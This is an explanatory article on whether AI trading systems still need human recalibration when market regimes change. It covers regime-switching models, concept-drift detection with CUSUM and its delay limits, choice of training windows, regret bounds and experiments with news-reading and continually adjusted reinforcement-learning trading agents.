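# Whether AI trading systems still need human recalibration when market regimes change

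## How trading models adapt and where people step in

An AI trading system is a computer program that buys and sells in financial markets by applying patterns learned from data. Some of these programs forecast the returns of individual shares, some split a portfolio between stocks and bonds, and some place orders based on the news. Quantitative funds choose their positions mainly with such models instead of having people pick each trade. These systems all learn from past markets, and the patterns they learn can stop holding after a crisis, a change of policy or a rush by many traders into the same position. The model then needs recalibration, which is a deliberate change to its parameters (the numbers estimated from data), training data, objective or risk limits to fit the new conditions. Traditionally, the people who built a model also recalibrated it. Many systems now retrain themselves,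 and some experimental ones rewrite their own instructions, so it is unclear how much of this work still needs a person.

### Regimes, breaks and drift

A market regime is a period in which returns, volatility (the size of price swings) and the relations between assets follow a roughly stable pattern. Ang and Timmermann (2011), in *Regime Changes and Financial Markets*, put the idea into one equation for the return y in period t:

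yₜ = μ(sₜ) + φ(sₜ)·yₜ₋₁ + σ(sₜ)·εₜ

Here s is the regime and ε is random noise. Each regime has its own average return μ, carry-over φ from the previous period and volatility σ, and a set of probabilities governs moves between regimes. If a calm market has a 95% chance of still being calm next month, calm spells last 20 months on average (1 divided by 0.05).

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, which makes earlier estimates misleading. Machine-learning researchers call this problem concept drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) defines it as a change in the joint probability of a model's inputs X and the outcome y it predicts, and distinguishes two types. In "real" drift, the same inputs now point to a different outcome, so P(y|X) changes. In "virtual" drift, only the mix of inputs changes. For example, a market can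 become twice as volatile while a given signal still predicts the same outcome, and a model may keep working. Real drift is the dangerous kind, and many researchers use "concept drift" to mean only this type.

Suárez-Cetrulo, Cervantes and Quintana (2025), in *ProteuS*, treat regime changes, structural breaks and concept drift as names for much the same phenomenon. They also note that real market data contain no record of when a regime began or ended, so researchers can check a detection method against the true dates only in a simulation.

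The relation between stocks and government bonds shows how different these changes can be. From 2000 to 2019 the two tended to move in opposite directions, so bonds cushioned a portfolio when stocks fell. *Stock-Bond Diversification Offers Less Protection From Market Selloffs* (Adrian, Kramer and Malik, 2026), an article for the International Monetary Fund, reports that since about the end of 2019 both have tended to fall together in sharp selloffs. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (2026) measures the six-month correlation between US stocks and a broad bond index, on a scale from −1 (always opposite) to +1 (always together). The correlation averaged about −0.11 from 2003 to 2026 but reached +0.52 in 2022, as the Federal Reserve tightened policy.

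March 2020 was a temporary shock. Treasury bonds rose in the first weeks of the pandemic, as they usually do under stress, then suddenly fell along with stocks in mid-March until the Federal Reserve stepped in, according to the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research (OFR, 2023). *The end of an era for the bond-equity relationship?*, by the index provider MSCI, reports that US stocks lost about 13% between 10 and 18 March while the yield on ten-year Treasuries rose by three quarters of a percentage point (bond prices fall when yields rise). MSCI attributed this to a rush for cash. Ang and Timmermann would class it as a jump, a regime that the market leaves almost as soon as it enters. A model refitted on those eight days would have made forecasts as if the rush for cash were going to continue.

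The change in how stocks and bonds move together in the early 2020s lasted, but it resembled an older pattern. The San Francisco Fed's *Financial Markets, Oil Prices, and Supply-Side Risks* (2026) tracks the relation using five-year windows. Stock and bond prices moved together until the early 2000s, moved in opposite directions for most of the next two decades, and have moved together again since the early 2020s. Inflation explains the difference. When investors worry mainly about weak demand, bad news lowers stocks, inflation and yields, so bonds gain as stocks lose. When they worry about supply, such as an oil shortage, bad news lowers stocks but raises inflation and yields, so both assets lose.

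The 2020s brought back a known regime for models with training data from the 1990s, but one that models with data starting in 2003 had never seen. Some changes have no precedent in anyone's data. For these, Ang and Timmermann have a separate version of their model in which the market never returns to an old regime. They suggest that it suits technological change and laws that are unlikely to be reversed. The 2020s may also include a little unprecedented change, since Adrian and colleagues trace part of the shift to heavy government borrowing.

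It is much easier to tell which of these cases a change belongs to afterwards. In October 2025 the stock-bond correlation had just dropped back below zero, and Oxford Economics' *Stock bond correlation will become positive again in 2026* (2025) forecast that the drop would be temporary, based on a view about interest rates and supply shocks. The San Francisco Fed's five-year window would barely have shown the drop.

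### The ladder of adaptation

Trading systems differ in how much of themselves they can change, and in what sets off the change.

| Type of system | What changes | What sets off the change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing in the model; only its positions follow the data | A person who replaces it |
| Scheduled retraining | Parameters, fitted again on newer data | The calendar |
| Drift-triggered retraining | Parameters, fitted again on recent data | A statistical test or an error threshold |
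| Online learning | Parameters, by a small step each time | Every new observation |
| Reinforcement learning | The policy, a rule that turns market conditions into trades | Rewards, in training and sometimes in live trading |
| Self-evolving language-model agent | Memory, instructions or code | The agent's own processing of its results |

A regime-switching model like Ang and Timmermann's can adapt to market changes without being refitted. It uses recent returns to estimate the probability of each regime, and its positions can shift accordingly. However, it is limited to the regimes it started with.

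Drift-triggered retraining runs in a loop, which Khan and Sadaoui describe. The program makes a prediction, waits for the true outcome, updates a running measure of its errors and compares that measure with a threshold. If the measure exceeds the threshold, the program retrains on a window of recent data and resets the measure. One common test, ADWIN, splits a stretch of recent errors in two and signals drift when the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain. Online learning adjusts the model after each observation, so it needs neither a drift test nor a retraining schedule.

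*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared several of these methods in 3,933 runs on artificial data, network-intrusion records and loan defaults, and found that the more adaptive methods did not always perform better. Among models that stayed fixed between retrainings, scheduled retraining beat both kinds of triggered retraining when drift was abrupt or gradual. Triggered retraining did better only when old conditions kept coming back. Error thresholds tended to use up the retraining budget on noise before any drift had happened, and ADWIN missed gradual drift. When the model also learned online, no retraining policy differed from never retraining by a practically important margin in any of 54 comparisons.

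That last result is the best argument for letting a model adapt without human help, but it applies only partly to markets. Dasari's online learner was a simple linear model that received the correct answer immediately after each prediction. When a model forecasts next month's return, the actual return isn't known for a month and is mostly noise.

A reinforcement learning program learns what to do instead of what will happen. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its policy towards the actions that earned higher rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025) gives a typical reward for finance as a weighted sum that adds return and a term for compliance with rules, and subtracts risk and trading costs. Developers can train a policy this way and then freeze it before it trades. Letting it keep learning in a live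 market is expensive because trying out actions there loses real money, and Hoque and colleagues warn that the usual mathematical guarantees of convergence may fail when the market's dynamics change. People also choose the weights in the reward, so if a break in the market makes the old balance between return and risk unwise, further learning will make the program better at pursuing that old balance.

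The newest systems are agents built on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, defines three terms for how these agents change, each narrower than the last. Adaptation is any update to an agent's state or behaviour. Self-evolution is adaptation that the agent manages itself and that persists from one decision episode to the next. Structural self-evolution is self-evolution that changes the strategy's code, the procedure for making updates, or the way the system's parts fit together.

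Much of what developers advertise as learning falls outside the narrower definitions. An agent that criticises and revises its own draft trade is reflecting within a single episode, which Xia and colleagues say does not by itself count as self-evolution. A program called FinAgent retrieves similar past trades and puts them into its prompt, but this leaves the underlying model unchanged, and the effect lasts only as long as the prompt. An agent that condenses a month of trades into a lesson and consults it the next month has changed in a lasting way, though its architecture stays the same. Xia and colleagues describe most of this work in trading as experimental. The broader label "self-modifying system" covers any trading system that changes its own parameters, memory, instructions or code based on its results without a person making the change, so it includes online learners too.

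### A momentum model meets a break

"Human recalibration" covers four separate tasks: noticing that the market has changed, deciding what the model should relearn, limiting losses in the meantime, and approving the changed model. A hypothetical example shows how they differ.

A small fund runs a momentum model on US stocks and Treasury bonds, buying whatever has risen over the past year and selling whatever has fallen. The model's developers fitted it to data from 2003 to 2019. They then ran a backtest, a simulation of the strategy on past data, and got an average return of 6% a year above the risk-free rate with a volatility of 10%. The Sharpe ratio, the standard measure of return for risk taken, is the first number divided by the second, or 0.6. The developers also noted the worst drawdown. A drawdown is the fall in a portfolio's value from its highest point so far, so a fund that climbs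 to 120 and sinks to 108 is in a drawdown of 10%.

Backtests often overstate how well a model will perform. Developers who try two hundred versions and keep the one with the best backtest are partly selecting for luck, because its parameters fit accidents of the sample that will not recur. This problem is called overfitting. Developers usually guard against it by testing the model on later data that they did not use to build it, but published research often neglects this step. Xia and colleagues found a proper time split reported for only 50 of the 80 trading systems they examined most closely, and an allowance for transaction costs reported for only 47.

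Now inflation rises and the central bank raises interest rates. Both assets have gained over the past year, so the model holds both, each sized to have an annual volatility of 7.5% on its own. The variance of the pair is 7.5² + 7.5² + 2ρ × 7.5², where ρ is the correlation. Volatility is the intended 10% at a correlation of −0.11, but 13.1% at the +0.52 of 2022. The fund is carrying nearly a third more risk than intended, and both positions are losing money. Adrian and colleagues worry about this happening to real leveraged funds that sized their positions using the old correlation.

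*Noticing the change.* In the first month the fund loses 4%. If returns followed a bell curve with the backtest's average and volatility, a month that bad would still occur about once every year and a half, so the loss is weak evidence of a new regime. An automatic test faces the same noise, and better software cannot simply remove the need to wait for more data. People sometimes have other evidence. Ang and Timmermann give the example of 1979 to 1982, when the Federal Reserve changed its operating procedure and interest rates began to behave differently. Someone who read the announcement (or, today, a language model that read it) could suspect a new regime before there was enough price data for a test. But Ang and Timmermann add that the explanation for a regime sometimes becomes clear only in hindsight.

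*Deciding what to relearn.* *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that a detected change need not mean retraining will help. In a set of card-fraud data, for example, Dasari found no consistent loss of model accuracy even though 190 of 428 input variables had clearly shifted. For the momentum fund, the right response depends on the kind of change. After a temporary shock, it may be best not to retrain at all. If the market conditions of the 1990s have returned, the developers should add data from that decade. If the regime is new, only the data since the break are relevant, and they cover just a few weeks.

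Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) formalize this dilemma in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*. They divide a model's forecasting error into three parts, according to its cause: a model that is too simple, too little data to estimate it well, and data from outdated conditions. A more complex model reduces the first part but increases the second, while a longer training window reduces the second but increases the third. The model and the window therefore have to be chosen together, and the best pair depends on how fast conditions are changing.

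Capponi and colleagues' tests on 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016 show how little a fixed rule helps. In the 1990 recession, models with medium and long windows did worse than a forecast of zero, and only the shortest fixed window had any value. In 2001 a long window did very well. The researchers' procedure for choosing the model and window automatically beat the best fixed window over the whole period, so software can take over a good part of this task. The gain in risk-adjusted return was modest (a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.33 against 0.30), and in 2008 the procedure's forecasts were barely better than those of the best long window. People still supplied the list of models it chose from. Even its forecasts explained only about 5% of the variation in returns, which gives some idea of how noisy market data are for any drift test.

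Fitting and checking a new model takes time. Dasari's experiments account for this delay, which many studies leave out, by having the old model keep making predictions until its replacement is ready. In the fund's case, the old model keeps holding stocks and bonds. Xia and colleagues list the usual ways to limit losses in the meantime. A drawdown stop halts trading when the portfolio has fallen by a set amount, such as 5% from its peak. Volatility scaling shrinks positions as price swings grow. A kill switch cancels all open orders and blocks new ones. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* argues for rules like these on the grounds that bonds stop offsetting stock losses when a fund most needs them to.

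All of these defences trigger without human input, and Xia and colleagues want the fastest ones kept as simple fixed rules outside the language model, which is too slow. People set the thresholds beforehand, such as 5% rather than 10%, and in a shock like that of March 2020 a tight stop can sell near the bottom. People also decide when to resume trading, and Xia and colleagues recommend a manual review first. A person can intervene more directly with an override, which replaces, scales down or stops the trade the model would have made.

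*Authorising the changed model.* After three months the developers have a refitted version with an excellent backtest. But they chose it from many candidates, largely on three months of data, so the risk of overfitting is high. A program could decide whether to deploy it, for instance by promoting the new version whenever it beats the old one on held-back data. This check is least reliable just after a regime break, when it matters most, because most of the held-back data come from the old regime. Xia and colleagues recommend logging every update, keeping a way to restore the previous version and, in many realistic deployments, having humans oversee the system at points such as regime breaks. They present this as sound practice, not as a finding that human approval improves returns.

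### Two different claims

A model adapts when some part of it changes in response to new data, so scheduled retraining counts as adaptation. The claim that no person is needed is broader, because it covers all four tasks and has to hold in the months when past data are the poorest guide.

Whether a trading model updates itself doesn't determine whether it needs human recalibration. An online learner may update its forecasts every day and still trade within risk limits that suit a different regime, because the learning doesn't change those limits. A frozen regime-switching model whose data include the 1990s might get through 2022 without anyone adjusting it.

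The two claims also need different evidence. Running a system beside a frozen copy of itself shows whether adapting helps, but it can't show that people are unnecessary, because people may have picked the candidate models, set the limits and approved the versions on both sides. Testing that would require running the same adapting system through the same regime change twice, once with people free to intervene and once without, and counting both the money their interventions lost and the money they saved.

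## How fast any system can detect and learn a new regime

Detecting and learning a new regime both take data, and each day's prices add only a little evidence about whether the market has changed. Statisticians developed ways to measure that evidence in the twentieth century, largely to catch faults on production lines. The limits they found hold for any rule that uses the same data, whether a program or a person applies it.

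### The CUSUM test

The standard tool is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, set it out for data that follow one probability distribution, f₀, until an unknown date and another, f₁, afterwards. The test has three steps:

1. Score each new observation X by Z = ln[f₁(X)/f₀(X)]. The score is positive if X is more probable under the new distribution than under the old one.
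2. Add the score to a running total W, and set the total back to zero whenever it would go negative: Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ).
3. Raise an alarm the first time W reaches a chosen threshold h.

Without the reset, a long good spell would push W far below zero, and later bad observations would have to offset that before they could signal a change. The reset also removes the need to guess when the change began, because W always equals the highest total score over all stretches of data that end today.

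For example, a strategy's daily returns follow a bell curve with a volatility of 1%. In the old regime its annual Sharpe ratio is 1, an average gain of 0.063% a day (1% divided by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year). The detector tests whether the ratio has flipped to −1, an average loss of 0.063% a day. Each day's score is then −12.6 times that day's return, so a 1% loss adds 0.126 to the total, W, and a 1% gain removes 0.126. If returns are added up without compounding, W is the strategy's current drawdown multiplied by 12.6, so for this particular change the textbook detector is the same rule as an ordinary drawdown stop.

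The threshold trades speed of detection against false alarms. Bartroff and Tartakovsky call a detector tuned only for speed "trigger-happy", and one that almost never raises a false alarm is slow to detect a real change. The usual way to set the threshold is to choose γ, the average time between false alarms when nothing has changed. This value can't be estimated from the data because it depends on how much a false alarm costs the fund compared with a late one.

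### How long the alarm takes

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, asked how short the delay could be for a given γ. The answer, to a first approximation, is

expected delay ≈ ln γ / D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, which is the average score per observation once the change has happened. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to false statements by language models, gives the intuition. Each observation after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and keeping false alarms as rare as one in γ observations means collecting about ln γ units before stopping. The delay here is a worst case, averaged over what happens after the change but assuming the least helpful history before it. Lorden proved that no detector can do better than this as false alarms become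 very rare, and that CUSUM does equally well. Bartroff and Tartakovsky add that in 1986 George Moustakides proved CUSUM to be exactly optimal at every false-alarm rate, by the same worst-case measure.

Suppose the fund accepts one false alarm every 1,260 trading days, or five years, so ln γ is 7.14. For two bell curves with the same volatility, D is half the square of the mean's shift in standard deviations. The flip from a Sharpe ratio of 1 to −1 shifts the mean by 0.126 standard deviations, which gives D = 0.0079 and a delay of about 900 trading days, or more than three and a half years. If daily volatility doubles instead and the mean stays the same, D is ½(4 − 1 − ln 4) = 0.807 and the delay is about 9 days.

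The 9 days roughly holds up, since a finer estimate comes out nearer 8. The 900 days does not. Lorden's formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare relative to the evidence that arrives between them, and with a shift this small, five years of returns contain only about ten units of evidence. Zhang, Rodosthenous and Hadjiliadis (2015), in *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem*, give the exact solution for a shift in the mean of a continuous stream of data. With δ for the daily shift in standard deviations,

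γ = (2/δ²)(eʰ − h − 1)

delay = (2/δ²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1)

Here 2/δ² is 126, so the first equation requires eʰ − h − 1 = 10, and the threshold h is 2.61. The second equation then gives a delay of 212 trading days, or about ten months. The first-order formula is wrong here because it implies a threshold of 7.14, which would produce one false alarm in about 626 years on these returns.

Calculations for discrete observations agree. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) computes the detection delay when false alarms occur once per 1,000 observations. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the delay is 243 observations, while the first-order formula gives 1,382. For a shift of a full standard deviation, it is about 10, while the formula gives 14. The formula is therefore a fair guide to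 large changes, but it greatly overstates the delay for the small shifts in average return that decide whether a strategy makes money.

Ten months is still a long time. At an average loss of 0.063% a day, the strategy loses about 13% between the flip and the alarm. Because CUSUM is a drawdown stop in this example, the same two equations also show what different stops would do, if the fund monitors them continuously:

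| Drawdown that sets off the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 trading days | 20 trading days |
| 12% | 1 year | 92 trading days |
| 21% | 5 years | 212 trading days |
| 30% | 20 years | 356 trading days |

The 5% stop that Xia and colleagues give as an example would halt this strategy about every six weeks even while the strategy was working well. It may still be the right stop for a fund that can't survive a 20% loss, because it limits losses, but hitting it is very weak evidence that the regime has changed.

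A flip to −1 is also drastic. More often, a strategy just stops working. When the Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0, the detection delay rises to 419 trading days at the same false-alarm rate.

These figures assume independent, bell-shaped returns, an abrupt and permanent change, and a detector built with the right distributions for both regimes. Real returns have more extreme days than a bell curve and volatile days that cluster, so a volatility test tuned on these assumptions would raise false alarms far more often than once every five years. The new distribution is also unknown in practice. Lorden showed that a version of CUSUM that searches over a range of possible new distributions achieves the same first-order delay, but the search adds delay that this approximation leaves out. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that later work extended the bound to dependent data under certain conditions.

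CUSUM is usually faster than its worst case, in which the change arrives when the running total is at zero, because the total is usually higher than that. In Moustakides and colleagues' example, the average delay falls from 243 observations to 206 if the change comes after a long period of monitoring with repeated false alarms. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which is provably the best test for that situation, still averages 194, so a more sophisticated detector could shorten the delay only slightly with the same data.

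Prices taken every minute give a much better measure of today's volatility than one closing price does, but they add almost nothing to an estimate of the average return. Information about a trend depends on how much time has passed, not on how often prices are recorded. Zhang and colleagues' solution already assumes continuous observation, so the 212 days apply even to a program that processes every trade.

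Watching more strategies can speed up detection. If ten strategies with independent returns all flip on the same day, a single test on the combined evidence takes about 46 trading days. But Zhang and colleagues study streams that may change on different dates and whose noise may have shifting correlations. They prove that the best worst-case delay for catching the earliest change is then no shorter than with a single stream, because the change may hit only one of them. Independence also tends to fail when a fund most needs it, as in March 2020.

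The same limit applies to human managers. A manager who reviews the strategy's returns every evening and decides when to stop it is following a stopping rule, however informal. At one false alarm in five years, the manager can't expect to detect a change in fewer than 212 days in the worst case. A manager who reliably does so either has other information or would also have stopped healthy strategies more than once in five years. The second possibility is hard to rule out from anecdotes, since people remember the crash they avoided better than the good strategy they stopped.

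### Which past data to keep

After a system correctly detects a break, it can still be useful to include older data when refitting the model. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that this often gives a lower average squared forecast error than using only data from after the break. Old data bias the estimate but also make it less noisy, and soon after a break the noise can be the larger source of error.

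The simplest case is a model that estimates only an average return. With m observations from after the break, k from before it, a volatility of s and a shift of D in the mean (no longer the divergence), the expected squared error of the estimate is

s²/(m + k) + (kD/(m + k))²

The first term is the noise and the second is the squared bias. For the same flip as before (s = 1%, D = 0.126%), the best k after 60 trading days is about 66. Slightly more than half of the ideal window therefore comes from the old regime. Using this window cuts the squared error by 26% compared with using only the 60 new days.

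The ideal share of old data in this example is s²/(2D²m), which falls as new data arrive. After a year it is one eighth. For the first 31 days the formula exceeds one, so the estimate with the smallest squared error uses all the past data. Pesaran and Timmermann prove in a more general setting that the ideal share of old data is higher when the break in the mean is small, when little time has passed since the break, and when volatility rose at the break. The first weeks of a financial crisis usually meet the last two conditions, so there is little reason to discard old data then, even if a system detects the break immediately.

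However, a fund that only needs to know whether to hold or drop the position would do better in this example using only the 60 new days, even though that gives a larger squared error than the 126-day window. The true average after the flip is −0.063% a day. The 126-day window's estimate averages +0.003% and has the correct sign only 49% of the time. The estimate from the 60 new days is noisier but has the correct sign 69% of the time. Someone has to choose whether to minimize squared error or to get the sign right most often, and software can then find the best window for that goal in a fraction of a second.

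Neither window gives a good estimate, because the typical error is about 0.13% with the new data alone and 0.11% with the best mix, while the true average is 0.063%. For the same reason, a few months of live trading is weak evidence about any strategy, including a newly refitted one.

Pesaran and Timmermann derive their results for a single break that has definitely happened, with no further break in the forecast period, and for predictors that past forecast errors don't influence. They regard the last assumption as clearly unrealistic in many cases. They also point out that analysts usually estimate the date and size of a break poorly, so their practical proposals avoid relying on either. One is to try many starting dates for the window and keep the one that would have forecast best recently, which they expect to work when the break is large and clear. Another is to average the forecasts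 from windows of many lengths, which they think likely to do better when the break is small. Both procedures run without human input, like the automatic selection of model and window that Capponi and colleagues tested.

A complicated model needs more new data than a simple average does. *When to Retrain After Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) examines how many observations to collect after a drift alarm before retraining. A model retrained too early fits noise, and waiting too long keeps an outdated model in use. The paper's program, CALIPER, starts collecting data when the alarm sounds. At each step, it predicts the next observation from similar past moments, then repeats the prediction with increasing weight on the closest matches. It triggers retraining once there are enough close matches and the accumulated error does not rise as that weight increases.

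On data from four fields, including human motion and an industrial process, CALIPER matched or beat the best fixed waiting period without being tuned to each dataset. But the method depends on similar situations leading to similar next steps, which is far more true of a moving body than of stock returns. If the data had as little structure as in Capponi and colleagues' tests, CALIPER might keep a fund waiting a very long time to retrain, or trigger retraining on a chance pattern.

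### When the market never settles

So far we have assumed that the market changes once and then stays the same. If it keeps changing, a learner never finishes learning, and the useful measure is regret, the total reward it misses compared with always taking the best action for current conditions.

A simple scheme shows how regret arises. Divide T periods into blocks of length B and start learning afresh in each block. Learning from noisy data costs about √B per block, and with T/B blocks the total is T/√B. Meanwhile the market moves within each block, so the lessons go stale. If V is the total amount of change over the whole time, staleness costs at most about B × V. Short blocks waste effort on relearning, while long blocks rely on old lessons. The best length balances the two costs, and leaves a total regret of about

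V^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi proved in 2015 that, for a broad class of problems, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The average regret per period is therefore proportional to the cube root of V/T, the pace of change. Both fall towards zero over time in a stable environment, but not in one that keeps changing at a steady pace, however long the learner runs. Because of the cube root, the average regret would only halve if the market changed at an eighth of the pace.

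This is the best that a learner can guarantee against every possible pattern of change with the same total. A market that returns to old regimes is easier, because a learner that kept its old models doesn't have to start afresh. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the problem, so it can't give a number of days or dollars. Retraining more or less often doesn't eliminate the losses caused by change. A person who picks the retraining schedule by hand is choosing B and faces the same trade-off as a program that picks it automatically.

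### The Window Dilemma

CUSUM assumes that a change happens at a specific time. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that detecting drift in real data is ill-posed, meaning that it has no well-defined answer. Most detectors, including ADWIN, compare two windows of data, so the result depends on where the windows begin and end as well as on the process that produced the data.

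In their example, a quantity with a standard deviation of 1 has an average that climbs in steps from 0 to 10 over 100 periods. A detector that splits the data in the middle compares two halves whose averages differ by only about 5. Moving the split towards one end makes the estimate for that end more accurate but the estimate for the other end less accurate, so no split recovers the two distributions the detector is meant to compare. Similarly, the stock-bond correlation appeared to have changed by the autumn of 2025 when measured over some window lengths but not others.

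Gower-Winter and colleagues also object that nobody can check the alarms, because the true dates of regime changes are unknown. Researchers usually judge a detector by whether the model attached to it becomes more accurate. This is poor evidence, because detectors that fire more often tend to do better, up to a point, even when their alarms are false. Each alarm probably helps by making the model retrain on recent data, whether or not anything has changed, and retraining on a fixed schedule would have the same effect.

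One study compared models with and without detectors on 11 streams of real data, such as weather records, insect sensor readings and electricity prices. An adaptive random forest, which combines many decision trees and replaces them when its detectors signal drift, was the most consistent method overall, but it could update after every observation. An ordinary random forest retrained on all past data was more accurate on 8 of the 11 streams when both followed the same update schedule. Electricity prices were the closest of the 11 to a financial market. On that stream, the adaptive forest was the most accurate method when it could update after every observation, at 88.3%. On the restricted schedule its accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 81.9% for a forest retrained only on the most recent data and 78.2% for the one retrained on all past data. Predicting that the last outcome would repeat was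 right 84.8% of the time. The study used default settings throughout, and none of the streams contained securities prices.

If a change is abrupt, the question of when it happened has an answer, so "ill-posed" doesn't fit every case. CUSUM also doesn't depend on one arbitrary split, because it considers every possible starting date at once. But it needs an old and a new distribution to compare, and choosing those is the same kind of judgement as choosing a window. Whether "the market has changed" depends on which change would matter to the strategy. A momentum fund might care about a reversal in trends and a balanced fund about the correlation between stocks and bonds, so the two could reasonably disagree about whether a given year was a new regime.

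Gower-Winter and colleagues want detectors to report where and how the data have changed, not just whether they have. They don't conclude that detection is useless or that the theory is wrong. Their proposal seems right for trading, because a fund would respond differently to a rise in volatility than to the loss of its predictive signal. Their argument gives people no advantage over detectors, because someone who looks at a chart has also chosen where it begins.

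### Information from outside the price record

No person or program can detect a small change quickly or learn much from sixty days of data without other information. These limits therefore don't show that trading systems need people. Getting around them requires more information.

CUSUM's units allow a rough estimate of how much evidence outside information provides. Suppose the central bank announces a new policy, and such an announcement is ten times as likely if the strategy has stopped working as if it still works. The announcement then adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the running total. After the flip in the Sharpe ratio, the strategy's own returns would take about 290 trading days on average to add that much. The alarm threshold was 2.61, so a further drawdown of about 2.4% after the announcement would trigger the alarm.

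The factor of ten is the weak point, because nobody has observed enough regime changes to measure it well. A manager who gives that much weight to every worrying headline will raise false alarms far more often than once every five years. If the true factor is two, the announcement adds 0.7 to the evidence, as much as about 87 days of returns. That would still be useful, but it wouldn't justify halting trading immediately.

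Outside information can help with relearning as well as detection. Pesaran and Timmermann find that knowing when a break happened can improve forecasts even if its size is unknown, because the date shows which data belong to which regime. But the date doesn't show what changed. If the fund knew only the exact day of the flip, it would still need 252 trading days of new data before the old and new averages were two standard errors apart. An announcement that also explains the change helps much more. Someone who believed in 2021 that inflation would become investors' main worry could have worked out that stocks and bonds would start to fall together, and could have cut the combined position before there were any new data to fit. Reasoning about causes can make up for missing data, although Ang and Timmermann's warning about hindsight applies here too.

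This used to be a strong argument for keeping people involved, because people could read the news while trading models worked only on numbers. It is weaker now that a language model can read the same announcement within seconds, along with accounts of how markets behaved the last time inflation rose. A person and a program with the same text and prices face the same statistical limits, and experiments would have to show which makes better use of the text. People still have an advantage when information never reaches the system, such as when a broker mentions on the phone that several other funds are selling the same positions, or when the fund's largest investor may be about to withdraw. Even then, the fund could enter the information into the system if somebody recognises that it matters.

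Some changes come without an announcement. When too many funds have bought the same shares, the first public sign is often that those shares fall together for no visible reason. Both people and programs then have little information beyond the prices, and they can react sooner only by accepting more false alarms.

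## Experiments with retrained and reinforcement-learning models

*When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, 2026) tested whether a trading program that reads the news copes better with a policy shock than one that uses only prices. The test covered the first half of 2025, when US tariff announcements shook the stock market. A language model read each day's news and company filings and scored them on measures such as how favourable the news was for a share and how much it mattered. A reinforcement-learning agent used those scores, along with prices, to trade the shares of 20 large US companies and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Yang trained the agent on data from 2023 and 2024 and did not update it afterwards, so the experiment tests whether better inputs can make recalibration unnecessary.

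| Inputs added to prices | Sharpe ratio, January to June 2025 | Sharpe ratio, July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.809 |
| News | −0.411 | 1.001 |
| Economic indicators | −0.007 | 1.099 |
| News and indicators | −0.267 | 1.038 |

The agent with news did worse than the price-only agent during the shock and better in the calm that followed. Yang argues that news about single companies is a distraction when one economy-wide risk drives every share price, and that the agent had learned to use signals whose meaning then changed. Such a change would be real drift, because the same news would point to a different outcome than before.

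However, none of these differences is statistically significant. Yang trained each version five times from different random starting points, and the starting point affected the results more than the choice of inputs did. One of the five price-only runs had a Sharpe ratio of 1.16 in the shock, so the other four must have averaged about −0.28. Yang estimates that the test had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3.

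The language model's news scores may also have been weak from the start. Yang chose the model's instructions using data from January 2025, when the scores predicted the ranking of the shares' later returns slightly better than chance. In February they did slightly worse than chance. In the shock, the agent with economic indicators, such as expected volatility and credit spreads, had an average worst drawdown of 34.8%, almost the same as the 34.9% of the agent without them. Yang still favours the indicators, on the grounds that they let the agent cut its exposure when conditions worsen. In the second half of the year, holding the index fund gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.756, higher than that of any version of the agent.

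### Adjusting a policy before each trade

Go, Deb and Banerjee (2026), in *Plan Before You Trade*, let the policy itself change every day. Their program, FinPILOT, combines a policy that has already finished its training with a separate model that forecasts prices. It repeats four steps each trading day:

1. Forecast prices for the next 50 days, then make 512 variants by adding errors like those the forecaster made in the past.
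2. Calculate what the policy would earn on each variant after trading costs, plus an estimate of what it would earn later.
3. Adjust the policy's parameters twice, each time by a small step that raises the score μ − λ√D. Here μ is the average of the imagined earnings, D is the average squared shortfall below μ, and λ sets the weight on this downside risk.
4. Make one day's trades with the adjusted policy, and start the next day from the adjusted parameters.

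The calculation in step 2 is simple because Go and colleagues assume that the program's own trades are too small to move prices.

Backtests of 2023, 2024 and 2025 compared each adjusted policy with a frozen copy, using five learning algorithms and two markets (28 Dow Jones shares and 22 currency pairs). The adjusted policy had the higher Sharpe ratio in 27 of 30 comparisons. On average, adjustment raised the ratio by 0.38 on shares and 0.22 on currencies, but on shares it also deepened the worst drawdown in 12 of 15 comparisons. All five frozen currency policies lost between 5.7% and 7.4% in 2024, and adjustment reduced all five losses.

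This is the best evidence among these experiments that continual adjustment can beat leaving a policy alone. The result of 27 out of 30 is weaker than it looks, because the five algorithms in each market traded the same year on the same forecasts, leaving only six separate combinations of market and year. The frozen share policies were also easy to beat, with average Sharpe ratios of 0.85 to 1.13, compared with 1.18 for buying and holding the shares. All five adjusted policies, however, beat buying and holding.

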